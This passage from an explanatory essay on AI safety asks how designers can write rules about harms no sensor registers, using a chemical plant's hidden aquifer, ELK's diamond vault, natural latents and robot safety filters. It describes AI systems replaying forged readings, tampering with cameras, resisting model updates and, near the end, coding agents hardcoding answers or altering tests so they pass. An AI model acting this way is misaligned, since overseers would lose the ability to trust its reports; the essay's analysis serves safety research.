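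The 2020 experiments used small grid worlds where the agent could see the whole state. Even with randomly generated auxiliary goals, agents avoided side effects such as pushing a box into a corner from which they could never retrieve it. A follow-up by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli the same year, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested the method in SafeLife, a larger game with patterns of living cells that an agent can easily disrupt. A single auxiliary goal, computed from a learned summary of what the agent saw, still prevented many side effects. This is encouraging for observation-based goals, but the agent could see the patterns at risk. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, a 2022 paper by Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, treats the method as preparation for a goal that the agent will learn later. If that goal is clean groundwater, the agent will have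 prepared for it only if its model included groundwater.

### Damage that changes no reading

A better sensor is the best remedy for much unobserved damage. The aquifer, for example, is hidden only because nobody has drilled a well. But however many sensors and tests engineers add, the basic limit still applies to their combined results.

The cause of a harm may be observable even when the harm itself is not. Nobody on Earth will ever see the colonists in Yudkowsky's ship suffocate, but an inspector can examine the air recycler before the ship leaves. Engineers could also put a tamper-proof flow meter on the aquifer valve and require it to read zero. This observation-only constraint excludes the aquifer plan without any sensor in the groundwater. Checking for causes doesn't help if the cause leaves no trace either, as in the Alignment Research Center's example of tiny machines that replace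 everything in a room with fakes and simulate the result of almost any experiment.

People still have to know whether the valve leads to porous rock or to sealed clay before they can decide to forbid a flow reading of 40 tonnes.

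## Do rules over hidden states do better?

If the designers know where the aquifer valve leads, they can build that knowledge into the software's world model and write the rule about the groundwater itself. With this kind of latent-state specification, the software infers a model of the world from its history, then scores the hidden state that the model predicts, regardless of how the readings will look. This removes the main reason to forge readings, and the rule can forbid damage that no sensor registers. But the rule works only if the model represents the damage, and robot experiments show that a learned model may not.

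### Three switches and a display

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposes this approach as an answer to the delusion box, the device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. He compares it to how he cares about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he is content. Watching a film on television changes what he sees without changing what he believes about the dogs.

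Hibbard's agent picks the model q that best explains its history h, giving shorter models a higher prior probability. It then scores the history by

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z),

where the sum runs over every course z that the model's hidden states could have taken. This is the same kind of averaging that turned a penalty on hidden harm into a rule over histories, and Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* confirms that the result is a function of the entire history. But the designer writes only u_q, the score for what happens in the model. The agent does the averaging with whatever model it has learned.

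In one of his examples, the world consists of three switches, and a display shows the agent the first and third. At each step, the second switch copies the first and the third copies the second. The first turns on if exactly one of the other two was on, except that 1% of the time it does the opposite. The agent scores a point whenever it correctly names the position of the second switch. It can also make the display show anything.

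The agent has to discover the second switch for itself. The display "on, off" is sometimes followed by "off, off" and sometimes by "on, on", so something else must affect what comes next. If the agent fakes the display for a few steps and then stops, the old pattern usually resumes at the point it would have reached anyway, so something behind the display must have kept going.

An agent that watches the real display can always name the second switch's position, because it matches the first switch's position one step earlier. If the agent fakes the display, the occasional reversals make its estimates less and less reliable until it is only guessing. It therefore leaves the display alone.

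Hibbard shows this only for two examples, and he notes that in a deterministic world an agent with an accurate model gains nothing by continuing to look. His game also rewards the agent for accurate beliefs. The plant's software would score points for clean water instead, so a reading is useful only if it might change what the software does next. If treatment is best whatever the sensor shows, the software has no reason to keep the sensor working. It has no reason to forge the readings either. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* reaches the same conclusion for any utility function that depends only on the true inner state and ignores the delusion.

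### Why today's model has to be the judge

Suppose the plant's software dumps waste in the river and replays old, clean readings. Its model gives a 95% chance of damage. Because the model predicts clean readings whether or not the river is damaged, the estimate stays at 95% no matter how many replayed readings come in.

The software could try to change its future beliefs instead. It could dump the waste, replay old readings for a year, write "treat" in its log and let the engineers retrain its model on the resulting data. Next year's model would then give about a 1% chance of damage. This plan works very well if the software's goal is for its future model to report little damage. It gains nothing if today's model is used to evaluate the predicted state of the river, because that model still gives a 95% chance of damage.

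Everitt and colleagues develop this idea as belief-based rewards. The reward function takes the agent's belief about the world as its input, and the agent uses its current predictive model to evaluate future events. One complication they point out is that a new model may encode the same belief differently. One model might represent 90% confidence that the river is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses only the first number would encourage the opposite behaviour after the switch, even though the river has not changed.

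As with changes to the reward function, an agent that anticipates a new model may resist a useful update or ensure that the model comes with a matching reward function. An agent that ignores this possibility has no incentive to influence later models if the reward function stays fixed and the model is private in the sense described earlier. Everitt and colleagues conclude that this approach solves input tampering only if the reward function can also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

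### A model with no groundwater

The approach has a serious weakness if the engineers train the model only on river data. The invented figures below assume that the 1% chance of damage from treatment comes from treated waste that harms the river.

| Plan | Chance of a clean reading | Chance of no damage, full model | Chance of no damage, river-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the waste | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
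| Dump in the river and replay old readings | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Dump in the aquifer | 0.98 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The river-only model still rejects the replay plan, but it rates the aquifer plan above treatment because that plan sends no waste into the river. Its estimate for the river is correct, but it has no variable for the water that the plan poisons.

More river data would not reveal groundwater that never seeps into the river, because that groundwater doesn't affect the readings. Hibbard's agent could discover the second switch because that switch affected what the display showed later. Under Hibbard's rule for choosing a model, the agent would even have a reason to leave the groundwater out. If a groundwater variable takes 20 extra bits to describe and doesn't improve any prediction of the readings, the model without it starts out about a million times more probable and stays that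 way.

Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about training. Learning to predict observations encourages a model to represent progress on a task only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress. In their diamond game, the agent can clear the fake diamonds from its view and see the real ones again, so keeping track of the real ones improves the model's predictions. The plant's software has never had a view of the aquifer, so keeping track of the aquifer wouldn't improve its predictions in the same way.

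Hibbard accepts that his method needs prior assumptions about the world. The designer writes a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent looks for something in its learned model that fits. If nothing fits, the agent fails or keeps looking. If the plant's software can't find "groundwater" in its model, stopping work would be a nuisance, but skipping that part of the rule would lead it to open the valve.

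### Wax that looked cool enough

Kim and colleagues tested what happens when a robot's learned model leaves out something that matters to safety. In the wax experiment described earlier, the robot's model turned each camera image into a latent state z and predicted the next state z′ for each possible action. A classifier gave every latent state a safety score r, with scores below zero meaning "unsafe". A safety filter then valued each action a by

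Q(z, a) = min{r, max Q(z′, a′)}.

An action's value is the worst safety score that follows it, assuming the robot acts as safely as it can from then on. When the planned action's value fell too low, the filter replaced that action with the one that had the highest value.

The team trained the models on 180 recordings of a person lifting the pan by remote control, and used the infrared images to label the moments when it was too hot. The colour-only filter was therefore trained on accurate labels, but it still failed in 85% of its trials, while the filter with both cameras never failed.

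The colour-only filter often intervened, on average at a lower temperature than the filter with both cameras. But it hadn't learned what to do next, so it usually left the pan on the hotplate. In one test, its model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would overheat the wax.

Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, meaning that the observations don't reveal whether the system is violating the rule now. They measured it with mutual information. Let Y be the label "safe" or "unsafe" and X the image. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image and H(Y | X) the uncertainty that remains afterwards, so the share of uncertainty that the image removes is

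[H(Y) − H(Y | X)] / H(Y).

The earlier figures for colour (0.221) and infrared (0.801) come from this measure, and both cameras together gave 0.853. The colour camera looked much better on accuracy than on this measure, since a simple classifier got 87% of the labels right from colour images and 97% from infrared. Accuracy can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. If the wax is safe nine times out of ten, a classifier that always outputs "safe" is 90% accurate but never detects unsafe wax.

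They also simulated a vehicle that starts out cool on a hot surface. In colour images, it looks burnt only after it leaves the surface. The multimodal policy, trained on colour and infrared, drove away before the vehicle overheated. The colour-only policy stopped on the surface and stayed there. Its designers had labelled the unsafe states by the vehicle's true heat, but the policy learned to avoid images that showed the damage, so the rule over latent states became a rule about appearances.

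### Rice in an opaque bottle

Kim and colleagues describe a second problem, the prediction gap, in which a model can recognise a failure after it happens but can't reliably predict it. They had a robot tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and counted more than five spilled grains as a failure. A colour image removed about 96% of the uncertainty over whether a spill had occurred, but it doesn't show whether an upright bottle is full. A touch sensor on the robot's finger can help determine that.

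In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for over half of the movements that then caused one. The model with touch made that mistake only once. A test of whether the model represents the present state correctly would have found almost no sign of this problem.

### Making a partly blind robot more cautious

For the wax, the team kept colour images as the model's only input but trained it to reconstruct the infrared images as well. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera. The colour images still removed only a 0.15 share of the uncertainty, but the extra training seems to have helped the model learn that lifting the pan cools the wax. This filter acted less consistently than the one with both cameras. It also acted earlier, at an average brightness of 0.52 compared with 0.70, on a scale where 0.75 counts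 as too hot.

For the rice, the team used the 50 recorded spills to reset the threshold at which the controller stops a pour, so that it would let through only about 12% of movements that cause spills. The colour-only controller then stopped at a predicted spill chance of 2% or more, and the controller with touch at 24% or more.

| Controller | Full bottle: spilled | Empty bottle: allowed to pour |
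|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

The two controllers were about equally safe, but the colour-only one refused to tip an empty bottle 82% of the time. Such unnecessary refusals are acceptable in a kitchen, but might not be in a chemical plant if they ruled out most harmless ways to treat waste.

Neither remedy would do much to protect the aquifer. The first needs an infrared camera during training, and the equivalent at the plant would be a test well. The second needs recorded examples of the failure, so somebody has to be able to recognise it. It also depends on new cases resembling the recorded ones, but software that searches for plans with a low predicted chance of damage is likely to find cases where its model is wrong.

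### Proofs about a model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want much stronger evidence than trials can provide. Their approach combines a world model, a safety specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in the model or puts a limit on the chance that it doesn't. At the plant, the verifier might prove that every plan the software can choose keeps the chance of damage below 5%.

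Without a world model, a verifier can check only how the software's outputs depend on its inputs, for instance that the software never sends the command to open valve 7. A world model lets the verifier also check what happens to the groundwater. Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow specifications to mention things that nobody observes, including how a group of wise people would judge an outcome.

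"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. A black-box simulator trained on data is near the bottom. Higher up are causal models fully audited by human experts, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. But the paper acknowledges that even perfect physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells. Similarly, whether waste reaches a well depends on where the clay is.

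A proof about a model also gets weaker as the model's errors add up. If the chance that the model goes wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance of error per day, a proof that covers a year guarantees only about a 69% chance of safety.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this approach only moves the problem around, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that time working out directly what could go wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the position paper's authors, calls this talk one of the two most substantive critiques.

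Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered a similar objection, that the world is too complex to model. They argued that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. They added that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

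The point about dangerous plans is weaker than it looks, because software can be very capable with a model that omits everything its victims care about. If it dumps waste to save money, its model has to include the valve opening, but not where the waste ends up. The reply about explicit assumptions is better. An expert who lists possible accidents can also forget the groundwater, and a geologist can check a written model. But the proof itself won't reveal a missing variable.

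### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of this approach, Safeguarded AI, has changed direction. It is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. When it began in 2024, its aims were to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind "gatekeepers" that check its actions in this way.

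David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the purpose because general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. In 2026, the programme also dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems and made cybersecurity its main focus, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

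In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training AI to building open-source tools for modelling and proof, and it is due to end in late 2027. By September 2026, ARIA was advertising rolling funding for cybersecurity work on its *Funded projects* page.

Software is a sensible place to start because a program's behaviour is much easier to model than an aquifer's. Ammann cites the seL4 microkernel, a verified operating system core that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Water and wastewater operations appear only in a long list of possible applications.

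The thesis also partly concedes Hatfield-Dodds's point. It predicts that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people will need to audit both carefully. It proposes monitors that compare incoming observations with the model. These would catch many errors, but not a mistake about clay that doesn't change any reading.

### What the designer has to assume

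An observation-only constraint needs an accurate world model too, but only for the readings. If the model predicts clean readings on 98% of days, engineers can count the clean days and correct the model if it is wrong. A latent-state specification also assumes that the model has a variable for the harm, that the rule refers to that variable, and that the model estimates it correctly even for plans nobody has tried. When the harm affects no reading, the software can't correct the estimate from its own experience.

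These extra assumptions can make a latent-state rule worse than a crude rule about readings. Suppose that, under the model, a cheap way of disposing of waste releases a harmless salt that triggers the river sensor. The model predicts a dirty reading every day and a 1% chance of damage. If it is wrong about the salt, the latent-state rule lets the software poison the river, and the software will treat the dirty readings as false alarms. A rule that requires a 95% chance of a clean reading would reject the plan.

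Designers can require plans to pass both rules. The rule about readings rejects the salt plan, and the rule about hidden states rejects the replay and aquifer plans as long as the model includes the groundwater. The treatment plan passes both. Together, the rules would also reject some harmless plans, including any that really did release only salt.

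## How can a hidden-state rule be tied to the right thing in the world?

Even if the software's model includes the groundwater, somebody has to connect the word "groundwater" in the rule to the right variable in the model. The variables in a learned model don't have English labels. The model might represent the ground under the plant as concentrations in ten million cells, or as the internal numbers of a neural network that nobody can interpret. The designer's "polluted aquifer" could then correspond to a complicated function of those numbers, or have no counterpart in the model.

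### The pointers problem

Wentworth's post *The Pointers Problem* begins with an AI system that shows you pictures of possible worlds and asks you to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news. You probably wouldn't notice, and would rank that world about the same as one where nobody is being killed. If the system also shows you news coverage of mass graves from some worlds and you rank those worlds low, it may learn only that you dislike reading about genocide.

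The system should serve what you value rather than your estimate of it. But Wentworth points out that people's values refer to things in their own models of the world, such as trees and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they sense. Some of those things may not exist. For example, someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to be happy and wouldn't be satisfied with just believing they are. An accurate model of the world contains no ghosts, so the system can't find anything in it that this value refers to.

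The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. The problem clearly has good answers in some cases. For example, trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and a mind with very different concepts could notice that examining one tree provides information about others.

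Asking people to rank the system's actions instead of pictures doesn't avoid the problem, because people would have to predict what each action leads to. Their models of the world may be wrong or may not include the action at all, as a premodern thinker's model didn't include genetic engineering. It is also hard to say what makes such a model accurate, because people usually judge a model by how well it predicts what they sense, and that doesn't test whether it is right about things they never sense.

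Suppose the plant's manager imagines the aquifer as an underground lake and wants the lake kept clean. The aquifer is actually water in the pores of rock. An engineer would sensibly apply the manager's wish to that water, since it is what comes out of the wells. But the manager's present model doesn't contain this answer, so the engineer has to guess what the manager would say after a geology lesson.

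In 2011 Peter de Blanc described a version of the problem that arises inside a single agent, which he called an ontological crisis. An agent's goal may refer to the states of its current model, so the goal may no longer be well defined if the agent replaces that model with a better one. For example, the plant's software might model the ground as three layers and follow the rule "keep layer 3 clean". If it later switches to a model with ten million cells and no layers, somebody has to decide which cells the rule covers.

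### What the labellers called a bridge

A designer could try to connect the rule to the model with examples. *Stable Pointers to Value II* considers a system that first learns a model of the world just by predicting well. It then uses human-labelled examples to learn a classifier, a program that sorts the model's states into "bridge built" and "no bridge built". Because the classifier reads the model's states rather than the camera's picture, a television in front of the camera shouldn't fool it. This approach also offers a way through an ontological crisis, because the system learns the classifier again from the old examples when the model changes.

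Another classifier fits the examples at least as well. It sorts situations by whether people recorded them as bridges in this system's training data. Suppose chemists label 200 descriptions of groundwater for the plant's software and get four wrong. The classifier "the water is clean" matches 196 of the labels, while "the chemists recorded this water as clean" matches all 200.

More negative examples would not help. If the designers added 50 cases where somebody swapped the water sample, and labeled them all "polluted", both classifiers would get them right, because the record would list those cases as polluted too. To separate the two classifiers, the designers would need a case that they label as clean and the record lists as polluted. Such a case cannot exist, because the label is the record. When a television is put in front of a camera, by contrast, one negative example is enough to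 separate a film of a bridge from a bridge.

The post suggests asking people about made-up situations, including worlds where nobody is labelling anything. A bridge in such a world is still a bridge, so people would answer yes where the bad classifier outputs no. But somebody would have to explain the learned model's states in terms people understand. This might be fairly easy if the model has familiar parts, but if it divides the world up in an unfamiliar way, the explanation requires much of the translation that the examples were supposed to provide.

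### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed a closely related problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine a vault that guards a diamond and has so many sensors and moving parts that only an AI system can operate it. A program called the predictor takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they like. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

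To predict the video after such tampering, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The designers therefore add a second program, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases where people can be confident of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in cases too complicated for people to follow.

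This training could produce two very different reporters. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and answers with that. The following invented cases compare the two.

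| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy theft | A robber carrying it off | No | No |
| Clumsy tampering during a theft | A hand taping a photograph over the lens | No | No |
| Perfect tampering during a theft | The diamond | No | Yes |

The direct translator computes its answer from the predictor's internal state, and the human simulator computes its answer from the video and actions. People can label the first three cases correctly but not the fourth, which is the one that matters. Both reporters match the labels in training, so they have the same error, and training doesn't favor the direct translator, which is the honest one. If people mislabel even one case in a thousand, the human simulator has the lower error because it copies the mistake.

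### Two remedies that might fail

One remedy is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool a second person who is watching, then use the operator's answers as training labels. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. The observer checks only 12, 17 and 90, so sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gives a wrong answer in training, unlike the direct translator.

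But a more thorough human simulator would also pass. It could simulate an observer patient enough to check for all 100 weaknesses, and it would find number 9. Its concepts would still be human ones, so if the AI system later corrupted the camera's memory through a quirk of transistors that no person understands, this reporter would miss the corruption and answer that the diamond was safe.

Christiano and colleagues then consider helping people to understand more, first with AI assistants and then by searching for the change to a person's model that most improves its predictions. In the worst case, they argue, the best model drops familiar concepts such as "diamond". This is the pointers problem again, because a person who adopted that model could predict the video very well but have no idea how to answer the question.

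Another kind of remedy is to use some other mark of honesty to distinguish the two reporters, since both fit the labels. The Alignment Research Center held a contest for such proposals in early 2022 and received 197, according to its *ELK prize results*. Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that the reporter's answers should change only gradually. For example, in a series of thefts, each robber puts up a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond. The first robber takes a second, the next half a second, and so on, until the tenth is too fast for the camera to catch. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical. The direct translator answers "No" to both, but the human simulator switches from "No" to "Yes". The designers could penalise reporters that give very different answers when the predictor's internal states are very close.

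This fails if similar predictor states can represent very different situations in the world. For example, a predictor might store its inferences as sentences. Inserting "not" would barely change the stored text but would greatly change the world it describes, so the direct translator's answers would change abruptly too. Other entrants suggested rewarding reporters for giving different answers about cases with identical videos. But a reporter could earn that reward by choosing at random among the answers a person would consider possible.

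These counterexamples show only that a remedy could fail. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy as soon as they can describe a case that defeats it, because they want methods that will still work on systems far more capable than people. They also find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, since the predictor has already worked out what is happening. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center describes some toy versions of the problem, including a small grid with a robber, and expects ordinary training to work on them, because imitating a person would be no easier there than translating directly. Imitation might be easier than direct translation in a large model of the real world, but counterexamples on paper can't show how often this happens.

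### Labels are observations too

Carnap and Lewis failed to translate claims about hidden things into claims about observations. A designer who trains a classifier or a reporter doesn't have to write down what "polluted" means in terms of readings, but the people who label the training cases still have to judge them from what they have seen. If two cases give a labeller the same evidence, even a careful labeller can't label them differently except by luck. The basic limit on observation-only constraints therefore applies to the training data too, with the labeller's observations in place of the software's.

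Chisholm's objection to Lewis applies to labels too. A polluted aquifer may not be labeled "polluted", because somebody may have swapped the chemist's sample, and whether that happened is another hidden fact.

Labels, though, only have to pick out one variable in a model that already has many, whereas Lewis needed observations to give the whole meaning of a claim. On Putnam's account of "polio", doctors could fix the word's meaning with typical patients and then apply it to a patient with no symptoms. Easy labelled cases could likewise fix the meaning of "polluted", so that it also applies where the pollution doesn't show. People are rather good at learning meanings from examples. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must do nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word.

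Tying a rule to the right thing is difficult because a label has many causes. Waste pollutes the water, the water changes a reading, the reading changes the chemist's opinion, and the chemist writes "polluted". In easy cases every link in this chain matches the label, so the label could refer to any of them. A designer needs a further principle to pick the right link, and several research programmes are trying to supply one.

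### Looking for the normal reason

The Alignment Research Center proposes picking out the usual cause of good readings. The designers collect cases where the diamond appears on camera because it is there. They look for an explanation of how the predictor's internal workings lead it to predict such pictures. For example, the predictor might represent a stable arrangement of atoms that keeps reflecting light in the same way. When a new plan also leads to a picture of the diamond, the designers check whether the same explanation applies. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames of video, the explanation doesn't apply, because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. Nobody has to think of this trick in advance or recognise it on camera.

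The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* gives a worked example. The game of life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. In the example, scientists can see only two cells, A and B, which lie 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each is on 0.1% of the time, so by chance A would be on and B would be on exactly 100 steps later 0.0001% of the time. The scientists see this 0.01% of the time, 100 times as often, and suspect that something travels from A to B.

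The scientists train a model to predict the two cells, and suppose it happens to simulate the whole grid. An explanation of the correlation between the cells would then mention five particular cells that appear together as a glider and meet no obstacle on the way to B. To test a new case, the scientists check whether those events occurred in the simulation. If gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation and some other pattern for the rest, the scientists can require an explanation to cover only 99.9%. They then flag a new case if *any* explanation that good fails to cover it. An explanation that leaves out the rare pattern meets that threshold, so cases caused by the rare pattern are always flagged.

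This method also flags some real gliders as anomalies. A "glider gun" is a structure that produces one glider after another. If gliders in the training cases formed only by chance, the explanation may include how they formed, and a glider from a gun would then be flagged. The Alignment Research Center considered this potentially serious because the method would be detecting anything unusual rather than gliders specifically. It suggested looking for the latest common cause of the two sensors' signals, so that the explanation starts with the glider rather than its origin, but was not sure this would work.

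At the plant, the method should flag the replay plan, because a recording is not the normal reason for a clean reading. The aquifer plan is harder to flag, because the river sensor reads clean for the normal reason that the river is clean. If the explanation went further back, it would include the plant treating its waste, and the aquifer plan would then look abnormal. So the tendency to flag glider guns happens to help here, and a successful fix that ignored where things came from would let the aquifer plan through. A designer could require both kinds of check, but the method would then flag every harmless new way of handling waste.

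This approach risks flagging everything. Suppose a red tanker is parked at the plant's gate today, which is rare. An explanation of clean readings could be restricted to days without a red tanker. It would account for nearly all the training data but not cover today, so today would be flagged. The same could be done for any day with something unusual about it. The Alignment Research Center hopes to exclude such explanations by their structure, since the tanker plays no part in explaining why the readings are clean.

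In late 2022 the Alignment Research Center had no adequate definition of "explanation", and it thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for real models would be impossible. If the Center succeeded, designers would learn when good readings had an unusual cause. They would still have to make sure that the training cases were clean, which again depends on the labellers, and decide which anomalies are harmful.

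### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell ask when two agents with different models must share a concept. Call the agents Alice and Bob. They make the same predictions about two things, X₁ and X₂, but each explains the connection between them with a latent variable of their own. Alice's latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know Λ, X₁ gives you no further information about X₂.
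- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions. You can estimate it very precisely from either of two well-separated portions of the gas, and once you know it, examining the molecules in one portion gives you almost no information about those in the other.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable Λ is natural, then any variable Bob uses that meets the mediation condition determines Λ, whatever else Bob's variable contains. X₁ and X₂ each carry the value of Λ, so they share that information. Bob's variable has to contain everything they share, or it would not explain the connection between them, so it must contain Λ. The redundancy condition on Λ is also necessary, because Bob could choose X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, and Λ is a function of each only if it meets that condition.

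The result is robust to small errors. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always reveals the first batch's majority side, leaving an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias can also work out that side, with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left.

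In 2026 Lorell, working with AI models, also proved a long-sought result about a looser definition. Under this definition, X₁ need not determine Λ, but once X₁ is known, X₂ must add no information about Λ, and vice versa. Lorell showed that whenever a variable approximately meets the looser definition, another variable approximately meets the strict one, with a total error at most 1,771 times as large. Others soon cut this factor to 96. The proof is computer-checked, but even with a factor of 96, the result is of little use unless the original errors are tiny.

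Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two large bottles of water from the same stretch of river. Each reveals how polluted the river is, and the pollution accounts for whatever the bottles have in common. The theorem then implies that any model that makes the same predictions about the bottles, and explains why they match, must contain the river's pollution in some form. Even if the software represents the river in a very strange way, an engineer could in principle find the right function of its variables, though the theorem gives no method for doing so.

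If X₁ and X₂ are sensor readings, the redundancy condition makes Λ a function of each reading alone. A rule about Λ is then a rule about readings, and replaying a recording on both sensors satisfies it. Using bottles of river water as X₁ and X₂ avoids this, since nobody can change what is in the river by replaying a file. For the groundwater, the equivalent would be water from two wells. But the theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about that water. The porous and sealed models predict the same river readings but different results for the wells, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It could connect the word "groundwater" to the right variable only after somebody had established where the clay is.

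One comment on *Natural Latents* raises the same concern, that people often care about things the usual sensors don't come close to determining. A reply adds that nobody has shown the theorem to be robust when the two agents' predictions agree only approximately. Two real models trained on different data will hardly ever agree exactly.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but a model of a chemical plant needs thousands. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with whole systems of concepts. *Condensation*, a post that explains the theory, compares it to organising notebooks at an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimise the total amount of text fetched. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, then differential equations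 should have their own notebook. Otherwise, when a visitor asks about both subjects, the clerk fetches the same material twice.

*Elementary condensation* gives an example in which a coin decides whether the topic is animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Naming a word takes 2 bits, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. If you store the three words separately, answering a question about the first two takes 4 bits. If you store the topic once, with a tag for all three words, the same question takes 3 bits, one for the topic and one for each of the two words, which is the least possible. If you tag the topic for only the second and third words, the first word needs its own copy of the topic, and the question takes 4 bits again.

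Eisenstat proved that any two systems of latent variables that score well enough on this measure will roughly determine each other's concepts. So if people and an AI system both organised their knowledge efficiently, they could translate between their concepts, even if they had learned them separately. The score has shown some promise in small experiments. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, a standard tool for extracting concepts from neural networks got 86% of the way to the best possible score. However, *Elementary condensation* points out that these experiments did not test whether two systems that score well agree, and that Eisenstat's paper gives no procedure for finding such a system.

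Nobody yet knows how much of the real world fits the theory. *Research directions in condensation* calls for examples less artificial than its own, which involves repeatedly rolling dice of unknown bias. It warns that many natural cases, such as the colours at different points of a scene, may not meet the strongest conditions. For example, to match concepts one to one, you would want to work out a tree's rough shape without seeing a particular branch, but if the branch is large you may need it. Weaker conditions still give a looser match, in which a few concepts in one system determine each concept in the other. That might be enough for the plant, where a rule about "pollution" could become a rule about a combination of four or five of the software's variables.

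The theory starts from a set of given variables, which can be thought of as the questions people want to answer. An advantage over schemes that start from sensor readings is that these variables don't have to be observable, so "Is this well safe to drink from?" could be one of them. But if the designers include that question, the software has to give it the same meaning and assign the same probabilities to its answer as they do, which is what they were trying to arrange. If they leave it out, even a perfectly organised model may have no variable that represents groundwater.

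### Rewards the agent cannot perceive

Kosoy's approach to rewards avoids matching one model's variables with another's. The agent never perceives its reward, but it could estimate it at any moment by running some experiment, possibly one that takes a lot of resources. The predicted observations under every course of action define the state, as in a predictive state representation. Two models that make all the same predictions therefore agree on the state, even if they represent it differently, so switching between them causes no ontological crisis. Kosoy also derives a limit on how much an agent loses by having to learn in this setting, which a designer cannot get for rewards that no experiment would reveal.

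The drawback, as described earlier, is that no reward can rank a clean aquifer above a polluted one if the agent cannot tell them apart. The designers' own knowledge of the aquifer makes no difference, because only the experiments the agent could perform count. If they want the rule to cover the groundwater, they have to give the agent some way to test the water.

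## What have experiments with language models shown?

Researchers can look for hidden harm in working systems by studying language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. Developers now run many of these models as agents that write code, operate computers and read the results. A programmer who can't check everything a coding agent writes usually tests the code. Like clean readings at the plant, passing test results usually accompany good work, but an agent can sometimes get them without doing good work.

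### Passing without doing the task

A faulty program can pass its tests even when nobody has tampered with them. In an example from Roger and colleagues, the tests for a function meant to add two numbers check only 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. A function that doubles the first number and ignores the second passes both. The test results are correct, just as the river sensor is correct under the aquifer plan, but no test tried 1 + 2. An agent can also do something closer to the replay plan, such as writing the expected answers into the program or changing the tests so that they always pass.

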